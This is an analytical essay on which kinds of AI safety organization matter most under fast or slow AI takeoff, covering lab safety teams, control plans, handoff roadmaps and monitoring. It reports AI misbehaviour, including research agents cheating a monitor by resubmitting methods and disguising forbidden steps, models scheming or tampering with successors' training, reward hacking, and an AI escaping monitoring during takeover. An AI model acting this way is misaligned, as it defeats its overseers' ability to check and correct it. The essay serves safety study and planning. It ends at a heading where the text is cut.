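# Which Kinds of AI Safety Organization Suit Fast and Slow Takeoff

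## What takeoff speed changes for the people working on AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. That harm could come from people misusing the systems or from misalignment, in which the systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. People work on AI safety at frontier labs, which are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and at governments, nonprofits, universities and policy think tanks. What they can accomplish depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

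A fast takeoff lasts days to months and gives the public little warning. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and powerful AI becomes important well before it surpasses humans. People who expect a fast takeoff have reason to care where they will be working when it begins, because they may not have time to change jobs, let alone found an institute or pass a law. Those who expect a slow takeoff can plan on new colleagues, new agencies and a public that is aware of powerful AI.

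These boundaries are close to the ones Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord used in an early essay for the Global Priorities Project. They measure takeoff from the first AI of near-human ability to either an AI that far exceeds people in almost every area or a world where AI does nearly all the productive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different boundaries in his book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

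Timelines are about when takeoff begins, not how fast it goes. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, publishes timeline estimates. One milestone in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Even if we knew exactly when that milestone would arrive, we still wouldn't know whether vastly superhuman AI would follow four months or fourteen years later.

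Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called an early start with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of early or late start and fast or slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its two authors do not fully accept it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human ability across most tasks.) One argument is that only a handful of labs need to coordinate now. Another is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and regulators, who mostly respond to events, have events to respond to. One commenter puts the ratio at ten to one for alignment research, without deriving it. Another objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that no company can simply pick a slow one. The objection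 counts against Altman's strategy but not against the claim that a month during takeoff is worth more. If that claim is right, it matters to anyone choosing an employer, because an organization that can make use of a month of takeoff is worth more than its output before takeoff would suggest.

### Measuring takeoff by world output

Measuring takeoff in calendar time requires a starting point and an end point, and people disagree about both. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoids this problem by using world economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. Christiano expects an eight-year doubling to end before the first two-year doubling begins.

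A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an enormous upheaval. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects a slow takeoff because people can generally build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. He thinks a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already bring almost as much growth and military strength.

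The word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post by Raemon on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use it to mean "smooth", while newcomers, including policymakers, take it to mean "a long time from now". A smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI starts speeding up AI research earlier. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

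World output is also a flawed measure of takeoff speed, because AI might improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to show in the total. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI-driven part can grow smoothly and still barely move world output until it is close to transformative.

A LessWrong reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a case where the measure works better than that. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human labor, human output stays near 1, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore nearly doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human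 output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output (the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25). In the four years before that, the total has grown by only about an eighth, so takeoff counts as fast. Both curves are smooth, but they differ in steepness, with the border between slow and fast at roughly a tripling per year. A fast takeoff in this sense doesn't require the sudden leap that many readers picture when they hear "fast".

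Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a fast takeoff, objects in his exchange with Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that world output may stay on its old trend until catastrophe strikes. He argues that regulation and habit hold back adoption, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time overall when other steps take most of it. His central expectation is growth of about 5% a year and then sudden catastrophe. Even if he is wrong about that, economic statistics may not move before a safety organization's last chance to change the outcome.

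The measure can also mislead in the opposite direction. AI 2040 is a proposal to delay superintelligence that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The economy still roughly doubles every year during the proposed slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Growth could reach that rate without a four-year doubling first, and the test would then classify the takeoff as fast even though people would have many years to act.

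Tom Davidson's alternative measures what AI can do. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he tracks the share of human jobs, weighted by economic value, that AI could perform. He predicted that this share would rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. His measure is closer to what a safety researcher needs because it counts a capability once it exists, before businesses adopt it. Even a four-year transition from useful tool to superhuman system qualifies as "slow", so the word offers little comfort. Hiring, security clearance, legislation and peer review all take calendar time, so months and years are the more useful unit for comparing organizations, with the output test as a rough check.

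### What "fast" bundles together

People who call a takeoff fast usually mean that it leaves less calendar time, but they also mean two other things. The public gets less warning, because AI has not yet caused accidents, layoffs or political disputes large enough to alarm anyone outside the field. The gap between what labs have and what everyone else can see also widens, because a company may build and replace several generations of models before the first of them reaches a customer.

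A slow takeoff often brings public warning and outside access to current models, but it need not. One lab might take three years to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and keep every model after the first for its own research. That takeoff would be slow, but the public would get little warning, and outside researchers would spend the three years testing an outdated model. Another lab might make the same progress in eight months but sell each model within two weeks of finishing it, and one of the early models might cause a disaster that makes the news everywhere. Legislators would have little time but would know what they were dealing with, and any university with an account could study a system close to the newest. A nonprofit that tests publicly available models might well get more done in those eight months than in the other lab's three years.

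The size of the gap also depends partly on political choices, not only on technology. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for making labs' research public, which would narrow the gap at any speed of takeoff. It concedes that this would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up hugely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

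Public warning is the least dependable benefit people expect from a slow takeoff, because a warning doesn't guarantee a response. Christiano wrote that the most powerful AI would emerge into a world where everyone was probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that the world was also alarmed about Covid, in its own way. Even so, he said, the American drug regulator carried on at a leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. One pandemic is weak evidence about AI, and governments did change much of daily life in 2020, but the example is a reason not to assume that frightened officials will choose the measures safety researchers would. This matters most to government institutes and think tanks, because they rely on those officials to act on their work.

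### Five kinds of organization and three measures

Safety teams inside frontier labs such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind work on the models that their employers are building. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog how its team audits a model at several points during development. When the team finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, rewinds part of the training and tries again. An outsider might run a version of the audit but couldn't rewind the training.

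Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced AI and advise government on it. Independent nonprofits do research or evaluation outside labs, universities and government. For example, METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Redwood Research works on AI control, safeguards meant to work even when the AI is trying to get around them. Academic groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, do research and train new researchers. Policy think tanks, such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write analyses and proposals for officials and legislators.

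Organizations this different can be compared by their leverage, access and speed of action. Leverage depends on whose decisions an organization can change, such as a lab's choice to delay a release, a minister's choice to require testing, or another researcher's choice of method. Access covers which models and facts the organization can see. Speed of action is how quickly it can do something about a problem after noticing it. An engineer who can edit the monitoring code might need an afternoon, while a committee drafting a statute might need several years.

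An organization can be strong in one respect, such as access to AI models, and weak in another, such as leverage over their developers. A tester with full access to a dangerous model has little leverage if they can only send the company a report. A minister who can halt a release by signing an order has plenty of leverage, but may not hear about the model until after it has been released. A short takeoff is hardest on organizations that act slowly, a secretive takeoff is hardest on those without access, and a takeoff without public warning is hardest on those whose leverage depends on worried politicians.

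### How the question arose

Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared takeoff speeds rather than organizations, and they favored a slow takeoff. Early safety research is nearsighted, they argued, because nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would see the threat more clearly and could direct their work better, which might make it several times more valuable. Concern would also spread, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. They also argued, with less confidence, that a slow takeoff would probably leave several actors with powerful AI, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it was and make the outcome less sensitive to the failure of any single system.

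They concluded from this that people should push for a slow takeoff wherever possible, but that people doing safety research now should focus on fast takeoff, because so little work would otherwise get done for that scenario.

The second conclusion relies on diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of total safety work improves the odds by the same amount, and that the total is a hundred times smaller if takeoff is fast. An extra year of research then improves the odds a hundred times more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Someone who gives fast takeoff only one chance in ten should still aim her research at it, because the expected benefit is about eleven times higher (0.1 × 100 against 0.9 × 1).

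How far to trust that depends on how much extra work improves the odds of success in each scenario. In a comment on the Cotton-Barratt and Ord essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether it matters how likely success is in each case. If a fast takeoff leaves researchers hopelessly far from a solution, a little more work there achieves almost nothing, and work does the most good in a middling case where success is within reach. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody's estimate of the difficulty is robust enough to support a large one. That seems fair, but the essay's first argument raises a second problem for its conclusion. If early research is nearsighted, research for a fast takeoff is the most nearsighted, because there is no later period in which to correct it. The essay's own example was AI that imitates the structure of the brain,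 and labs went on to build something else.

They also warned that a technical researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing what to work on, but someone choosing a strategy cannot reasonably do the same, because the strategy can make a fast takeoff more or less likely. By this argument, a think tank and a research group with the same beliefs about AI could both be right to plan for different takeoff speeds.

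Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that takeoff speed affects who does alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so people trying to prevent catastrophe do most of the alignment research that ever happens. Their job is the ordinary scientific one of solving the problem. In a slow takeoff, misalignment first appears as a defect in commercial products, and companies assign many engineers to it because the products won't work otherwise. People worried about catastrophe are then a minority whose job is to guess what industry will leave undone and work on that.

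The argument changed how Shlegeris saw some well-known research. Researchers had proposed methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, including "debate", where one AI argues against another in front of a human judge, and IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), where people use the current model to help train its successor. He had thought that nobody else would have come up with these methods. He came to think that companies would use the simple versions anyway, and that the real contribution was to work out where such methods stop being enough. His slogan for this is "IDA is futurism, not a proposal," which he calls slightly exaggerated.

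Shlegeris, Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that far more safety work would get done in a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take this as a reason to concentrate on the fast case, while Shlegeris thinks the slow case calls for a different skill, because choosing a project there requires predicting what will become obvious, to whom, and when. That is easier for someone who can see what the companies are already doing, so access to them matters in a slow takeoff too, though not because time is short.

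Labs now run substantial alignment programs, as one would expect from the slow-takeoff picture. Anthropic's program is a poor test of that picture because, by Shlegeris's own account, the company employs many people who would try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice. Its research is therefore consistent with either fast or slow takeoff. A lab with few such people that did the work anyway for commercial reasons would be a better test.

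### Greenblatt's five plans

A forecast of takeoff speed leaves out whether anyone in charge wants to be careful. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, puts that question first in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). He describes five scenarios, Plans A through E, ordered from the most political will to the least. Each has a lead time, which is how long a developer or country could slow down before its nearest rival caught up. In Plan A, an international agreement provides that time, so nobody has to be ahead of a rival to slow down.

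| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety work | Main actor | Greenblatt's estimate of AI takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Governments acting together | About 7% |
| B | High in the United States | 1 to 3 years | The US government | Between 7% and 75% |
| C | Moderate: the leading lab is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | The leading lab | Between 7% and 75% |
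| D | Low, with minimal support from the institution | Little or none | A small team inside a lab, with limited computing power | Between 7% and 75% |
| E | Almost none | None | Nobody with a mandate; the useful work is to raise political will | About 75% |

The percentages are one forecaster's judgment, and there are no past takeoffs to check them against. Greenblatt thinks a takeover is more than ten times as likely if nobody makes a serious effort as it is if governments cooperate for a decade. He still concludes that most work should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leadership of AI companies especially important.

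Under C and D, the lab aims for a handoff, the point at which people leave the direction of further AI development and safety work to AI systems. The lab has months or less, which is too little time to solve alignment by human effort, so it tries to produce an AI that it can plausibly trust to continue the work. In an interview, *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt describes how this might fail, with people still trying to follow the work they have handed over while the AI uses part of the company's computing power without any monitoring.

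Political will and takeoff speed affect each other. In Plan A, takeoff is slow because governments have decided to make it slow, while a fast takeoff leaves less time for political will to form. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, describes a lab where only ten worried employees are making a serious effort against misalignment, much as in Plan D. He thinks some competitive companies will probably have no more will than this if timelines are short. This claim is about how soon takeoff starts, and it could hold whether takeoff lasts three months or ten years.

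Takeoff speed also doesn't determine which of Greenblatt's plans the world ends up in. If AI took a decade to go from human level to far beyond it and the labs stayed complacent throughout, the takeoff would be slow but the world would still be in Plan D or E. A lab whose leaders had accepted the danger years earlier could enter a fast takeoff with Plan C ready and use its lead of a few months for safety work. Greenblatt's own hopes cover more than one of these worlds. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) lists him among the people behind AI 2040, whose "Plan A" is likewise an international slowdown.

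Safety organizations need to forecast lead time as well as takeoff speed, because policy can change lead time even when the technology stays the same. A think tank that helped move the United States from Plan D to Plan B would increase lead time from almost none to a year or more. A small team inside a lab cannot do that, but it can have its safeguards running even if the think tank fails.

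## The case for safety teams inside frontier labs

The argument for working inside a frontier lab is strongest in a fast takeoff. If a lab keeps its most important models for its own research, only its staff can study or retrain them. Outsiders could press the lab to stop, but first they would have to learn that something was wrong and then convince a regulator or a legislature, and the takeoff might be over by then. The lab would also have to rely mostly on people who already work there, because new researchers need time to get access and learn the code.

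The first step is the easiest to doubt, because a lab might keep releasing its models even while progress is very fast. Working at the lab may also not be enough. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggests that AI could let a company run with a tiny core staff, who build superintelligence in secret while everyone else carries on as before. A safety researcher outside that core would know little more than the public. Even if every step holds, the argument only covers where people should be when takeoff begins. It doesn't show that they would do better research inside a lab in the years before.

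Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* explains why its safety team puts so much effort into the cycle of auditing, rewinding and retraining. Researchers might need many years to understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a training method will work, and a company with competitors can't count on having that long. The alternative is trial and error on the real model, with about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, including provoking bad behavior and examining the model's internal workings.

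Trial and error can weaken the checks, because every time the team retrains a model until it passes, it also selects a little for models that are good at passing. Anthropic thinks a lab with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without spoiling them. If the lab has only two or three and is unlucky, a handful of repeats could let a dangerous model through. Anthropic also expects the approach to become less reliable once models are well beyond human ability. By then it hopes to have AI systems that can do much of the safety research.

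### Ten people at a careless lab

Anthropic's plan assumes an employer that wants to find misalignment. Shlegeris starts from a gloomier assumption in *Ten people on the inside*, where he distinguishes four levels of caution. The most careful developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this standard. The second level is a reasonable developer too rushed to carry out its safety measures carefully. The third is an unreasonable developer that is equally rushed, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth is a developer in a war for survival, which considers losing to the enemy as bad as losing to its own AI.

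The ten people work for the unreasonable developer, which sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Like many startups, it lets employees go ahead with things they care about, so the ten can install safeguards as long as nobody minds much. They have little political capital. Shlegeris judges what they can get away with by whether the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

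He gives them the same three aims a responsible developer would have. They would gather concrete evidence of danger, in the hope that their colleagues or outsiders start to care. They would add safety measures that make the AI less likely to escape or do other serious damage. They would also do alignment research, so that the AI is as trustworthy as they can make it when the company begins to rely on it for important decisions.

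The safety measures have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten with 3% of the company's computing power, though some readers think he overestimates both their computing power and their influence. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will undo anything that gets in the way of other people's work. It might keep a program that reads its AI agents' logs overnight, but it would probably drop a rule that engineers need approval before starting an agent as soon as there was a deadline to meet. The ten can make their own tools as complicated as they like if nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity, and Shlegeris says that thinking this through made him more enthusiastic about such safeguards.

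The ten's priorities also depend on how their company compares with the other labs. If the careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on exportable research, which the leader could easily adopt. If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are careless, the ten should try to keep their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the common good to people elsewhere.

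Shlegeris expects far more worried people outside the company than inside it during the dangerous period. Outsiders can supply methods and advice, but someone inside has to implement them, so he thinks having ten people inside is much better than having none. He doesn't estimate how much they would reduce the risk. The scenario is more useful for deciding what to prepare, since these ten people couldn't use a safeguard that needs a large budget and a cooperative chief executive.

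### What a responsible lab would do with its lead

A lab that took the danger seriously would have more options. AI 2040, published by the AI Futures Project, includes an alignment roadmap for the less hopeful Plan C, in which the leading company spends its lead on safety. The roadmap is for a company one to twelve months ahead. Greenblatt and his co-author call it "a very rough draft". They recommend it but expect companies to do something much less reasonable.

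The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the lab's research labor about three times as productive, or can do nearly all of what a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, models are too weak to pose an existential threat by themselves or to speed up safety research dramatically. The safety team builds what it will need later, such as tests of the lab's safeguards and deliberately misaligned models for trying out fixes. Building good tests could be most of the team's overall work.

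In the second phase, AI does much more of the safety research, but it may also be capable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The team has to get good work out of systems it can't yet trust. It worries most that a misaligned model will tamper with the training of its successor. The team also uses AI to gain time, for example by developing technology that lets countries check whether others are keeping to an agreement. If the team catches a model scheming, the company should tell the public and keep thorough records, because rival companies and governments may suspect that someone staged the incident.

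The pause begins when the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and the remaining safety work, but people can't yet trust them to do it. The lab stops making them more capable while the safety team tries to make them trustworthy and tests whether it has succeeded, including on open-ended research that people find hard to check. After the handoff, the people at the lab no longer need a plan of their own, but the AI systems will still need some time, so the pause uses most of the lead and not all of it.

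Pausing this late means the lab spends longer using models that might be scheming, but the team gets more done in each month of the pause. Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI help. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the uplift for safety research is the uplift for AI research raised to the power of 0.6, because safety research tends to be harder to check.

| Uplift for AI research | Uplift for safety research | Safety work done in a six-month pause, in months at the old speed |
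|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1.9 | About 12 |
| 15 | About 5.1 | About 30 |

On these figures, waiting gives the team about a year and a half of extra work. But the exponent is a guess, and if it were 0.3, waiting would add only about five months, which might not be worth the added danger.

The roadmap also depends on a chief executive who agrees to pause. A safety team can prepare for the pause and argue for it, but can't order it. Greenblatt and his co-author expect companies to keep scaling past the point where they should pause, and to hand over control without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AI is doing. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company followed the plan.

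Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a similar plan in 2025 for an imaginary responsible lab called Magma. The name comes from Holden Karnofsky's earlier exercise on how such a lab might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. Clymer's Magma also develops AI as fast as it can until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Before then, it spends most of its safety effort on preparation, mainly warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and improving security. In Clymer's plan, Magma can finish its task by building AI that safely replaces its human researchers, helping bring about a long coordinated pause, or giving up its place in the race.

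The roadmap also includes that last option, which it calls "self-immolation". The company would let itself fall behind, put everything into safety and offer the results to whoever overtook it. This sacrifice would also give governments reason to believe that the company was afraid. Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that any chief executive would agree to it. Without it, outsiders would have to place a good deal of trust in a lab following either plan, because until the pause begins, a responsible lab would develop AI about as fast as a reckless one.

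### Whether AI can do the team's research

These plans all count on AI to do safety research that people won't have time for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a limited version of this with Anthropic's models. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training bad behavior out of small, publicly available models. The ten target failures were:

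- sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer to agree with the user
- compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants
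- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. All five could see one another's results. They weren't allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

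The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine scores on the three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that showed no improvement on just one benchmark got a combined score of zero.

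According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run by all five agents costs about $960, excluding the chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

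The comparison favored the agents, though, because they could learn from their results, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a score. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it, and that researchers at frontier labs might have done better than their volunteers. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, for deception, the agents had closed 85% of the gap by the end of their runs, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

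A second result is harder to explain by unequal conditions. The 30 runs that the researchers started from human ideas did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For failures like these, a safety team may not need to supply the ideas, though people still had to choose or build the benchmarks.

All of that is weak evidence for working inside a lab, because the models were small and public, the researchers have released their code, and a university could repeat most of the work. A smaller test did need an insider. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early, unreleased version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison favors Sonnet, which was working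 directly to improve its results on the audit that produced both scores, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more than ten failures. Still, the test is close to what the fast-takeoff plans require, since a weaker model helped to align a stronger one that no outsider could have trained.

A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A few disguised forbidden steps to get them past the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, and warns that future models may not. In a fast takeoff, a lab that relied on such agents would face the same problem, but the agents would be more capable and the lab would have less time to check their work.

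The bigger limitation is that all of these failures already had benchmarks. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The roadmap most needs that kind of research before a handoff, and its authors expect AI to be worst at it. The study makes a large uplift more believable for routine alignment training, but provides little evidence about the problems that could decide whether a handoff is safe.

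### Insiders in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff weakens the case for any one person working on safety inside a lab, because companies will assign engineers to visible failures for commercial reasons, as Shlegeris argued in 2022. If a few AI agents can then fix a well-understood failure over a weekend, a lab doesn't need many people motivated by safety to get that work done.

The value of adding one more person to a lab's safety team also depends on the team's size. If every doubling of a lab's safety staff does the same amount of good, the eleventh person at one lab adds nearly fifty times as much as the 501st at another. This comparison ignores how dangerous each lab is and whether its leaders listen. A careless lab is probably more dangerous, which makes the eleventh person more valuable, but it is also less likely to take her advice.

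Shlegeris reaches a similar view in the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*. He has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough. Most had found the work very unpleasant and believed their research would go better elsewhere. He still usually advises people in that position to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks one more person adds much less to the safeguards the company puts into practice, though it might still make sense to do research there that others can use.

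Insiders still have an advantage in a slow takeoff because they see new failures first. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they have only just appeared in the most capable models, or were too minor in earlier ones to seem worth measuring. Others may show up only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which makes every experiment slow and expensive. Commercial pressure won't help much with a failure that no customer has noticed, so someone on the staff has to notice it, build a test for it and persuade colleagues to run it routinely.

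Over several years, safety work inside labs can change their products and habits. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on coding tasks and reduced it by adjusting its usual training. Anthropic described the problem in the document published with the model, and it argues that labs should share such lessons so that other developers can avoid the same danger and governments can respond. One episode doesn't establish an industry norm, but a slow takeoff leaves time for many more, and for customers and regulators to start expecting the same tests from every lab.

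A slow takeoff also lets people put off choosing an employer. Someone who expects one can work elsewhere for a few years, see which labs are ahead and which are short of safety staff, and then apply. But waiting leaves less time inside the company to learn whose support a proposal needs, and Shlegeris says that at least some of his ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

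## The case for independent nonprofits

Someone who puts off joining a lab can work at an independent nonprofit in the meantime, and may have good reasons to stay there once takeoff begins. Nonprofits evaluate models, develop methods that labs can adopt, and investigate or criticize labs in public. Each of these jobs depends on the labs in a different way.

Evaluation requires the most access. An evaluator has to run the model, preferably before its release, and know how the lab uses and monitors it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and review non-public evidence. METR assessed what harm AI agents could do inside each company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.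 According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, one tester spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and worked out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. Independence makes this kind of comparison possible, because a lab has a commercial interest in passing its own tests and its rivals are unlikely to let its staff examine their unreleased models.

A nonprofit needs less help from labs to develop methods. It can try out a monitoring technique on publicly available models and mainly needs a lab to adopt the result. It also has no commercial reason to keep a good technique from a lab's competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when labs keep safety research to themselves, their teams duplicate one another's work, and one lab may build more capable models without another's safety techniques.

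Criticism requires the least, since a critic can often work from what a lab has published. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* questioned whether Anthropic had met its own security standard. Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections, known as ASL-3, once a model became dangerous enough. The company lowered the security requirement, and Greenblatt suspected that its protections would not have met the old one, so it might have been out of compliance before the change. He also listed ways it could have complied, such as temporary measures too burdensome to keep up. An employee who asked the same question internally might have gotten a better answer, but the exchange would not have been public.

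### Irving's change of mind

Geoffrey Irving used to think most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a lab. When he left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2023, he expected to give up technical research and advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote when he stepped down as the institute's chief scientist, he calls his old view "a bad take".

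Irving still thinks some work is easiest to do inside a lab, including research that needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at full scale or complete access to the internal workings of the most capable models. Lab teams are best placed to do this work, so they do a lot of it and easily come to see it as the work that matters. Irving thinks this tendency, along with lab culture and some groupthink, has left the labs' safety teams with a fairly narrow set of strategies. He doubts these will be enough and hopes independent groups will find others that work.

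The value of a different strategy depends on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the others. Suppose every lab relies on one approach that has a 30% chance of working. A nonprofit pursuing an unrelated approach with a 10% chance would raise the chance that at least one approach works to 37%. If the nonprofit instead joined the labs on their approach, its work would add nothing if that approach was wrong from the start.

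Irving has worked in both settings, but his argument rests on his own impressions, and he has a stake in it because he is about to start a nonprofit for alignment research. His recent experience also comes from a government institute. He writes that some of its work is good because it happens inside the government, and some because the institute is an independent research organization with talented staff. A new nonprofit can count on only the second advantage.

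AI control is an example of research that outsiders could start early. When Irving's institute began working on it, no developer had control safeguards, so the researchers had one team simulate the defenses and another attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check what their AI agents have done. This sequence makes it plausible that outsiders can prepare a safeguard before any lab uses it, though Irving doesn't claim that outside research led to those monitors.

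### Research that a careless lab could use

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris hopes that outsiders will use exportable research to multiply the efforts of the ten worried employees at a careless lab. The research they should do depends on whether that lab is the sole leader.

If one irresponsible lab leads, it is the only customer that matters to outside safety groups, and it has little interest in their work. Outsiders should therefore build tools that the ten people on its safety team can install themselves. Readers disagree about whether the ten would get 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter starts from 1%, because ten people would be about 1% of a thousand researchers, and then goes higher because some safety work is reasonable from the company's point of view too. Another estimates about 0.3%, because the company would find the team's work less useful than everyone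 else's. Suppose a monitor needs 2% of the company's computing power to read every agent's logs. A 3% budget would cover that, but with 0.3% the monitor could read only 15% of the logs. An outside group could usefully build a filter that uses little computing power to pick out which logs to read.

The more skeptical commenter also thinks that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. The exception they can imagine is monitoring after the fact, especially if the same system produces analysis that the company wants for its own reasons. A nonprofit could therefore design a monitor that also reports ordinary failures, such as agents that get stuck and waste computing power.

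Outsiders can also help produce evidence of danger. A careless company might stop its employees from gathering or publishing such evidence, but it might also distrust research done elsewhere. Outsiders could partly solve both problems by publishing a test that employees can repeat on the company's own model.

If several labs are about equally advanced and some are irresponsible, the ten will be busy at their own lab, and outsiders should favor methods that many companies can use. Suppose four labs each account for a quarter of a small total risk. A tool that halves the risk at one lab removes an eighth of the total risk, while a general method that cuts the risk by a fifth at all four removes a fifth. If nearly all the risk came from one leading lab, a tool built for that lab would be much better.

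Outsiders may not know which situation they are in, because labs keep important facts about their capabilities private. A general method that is simple to adapt to one company is a reasonable hedge, but only someone familiar with that company's systems can say what needs adapting.

### Where the safety researchers will be

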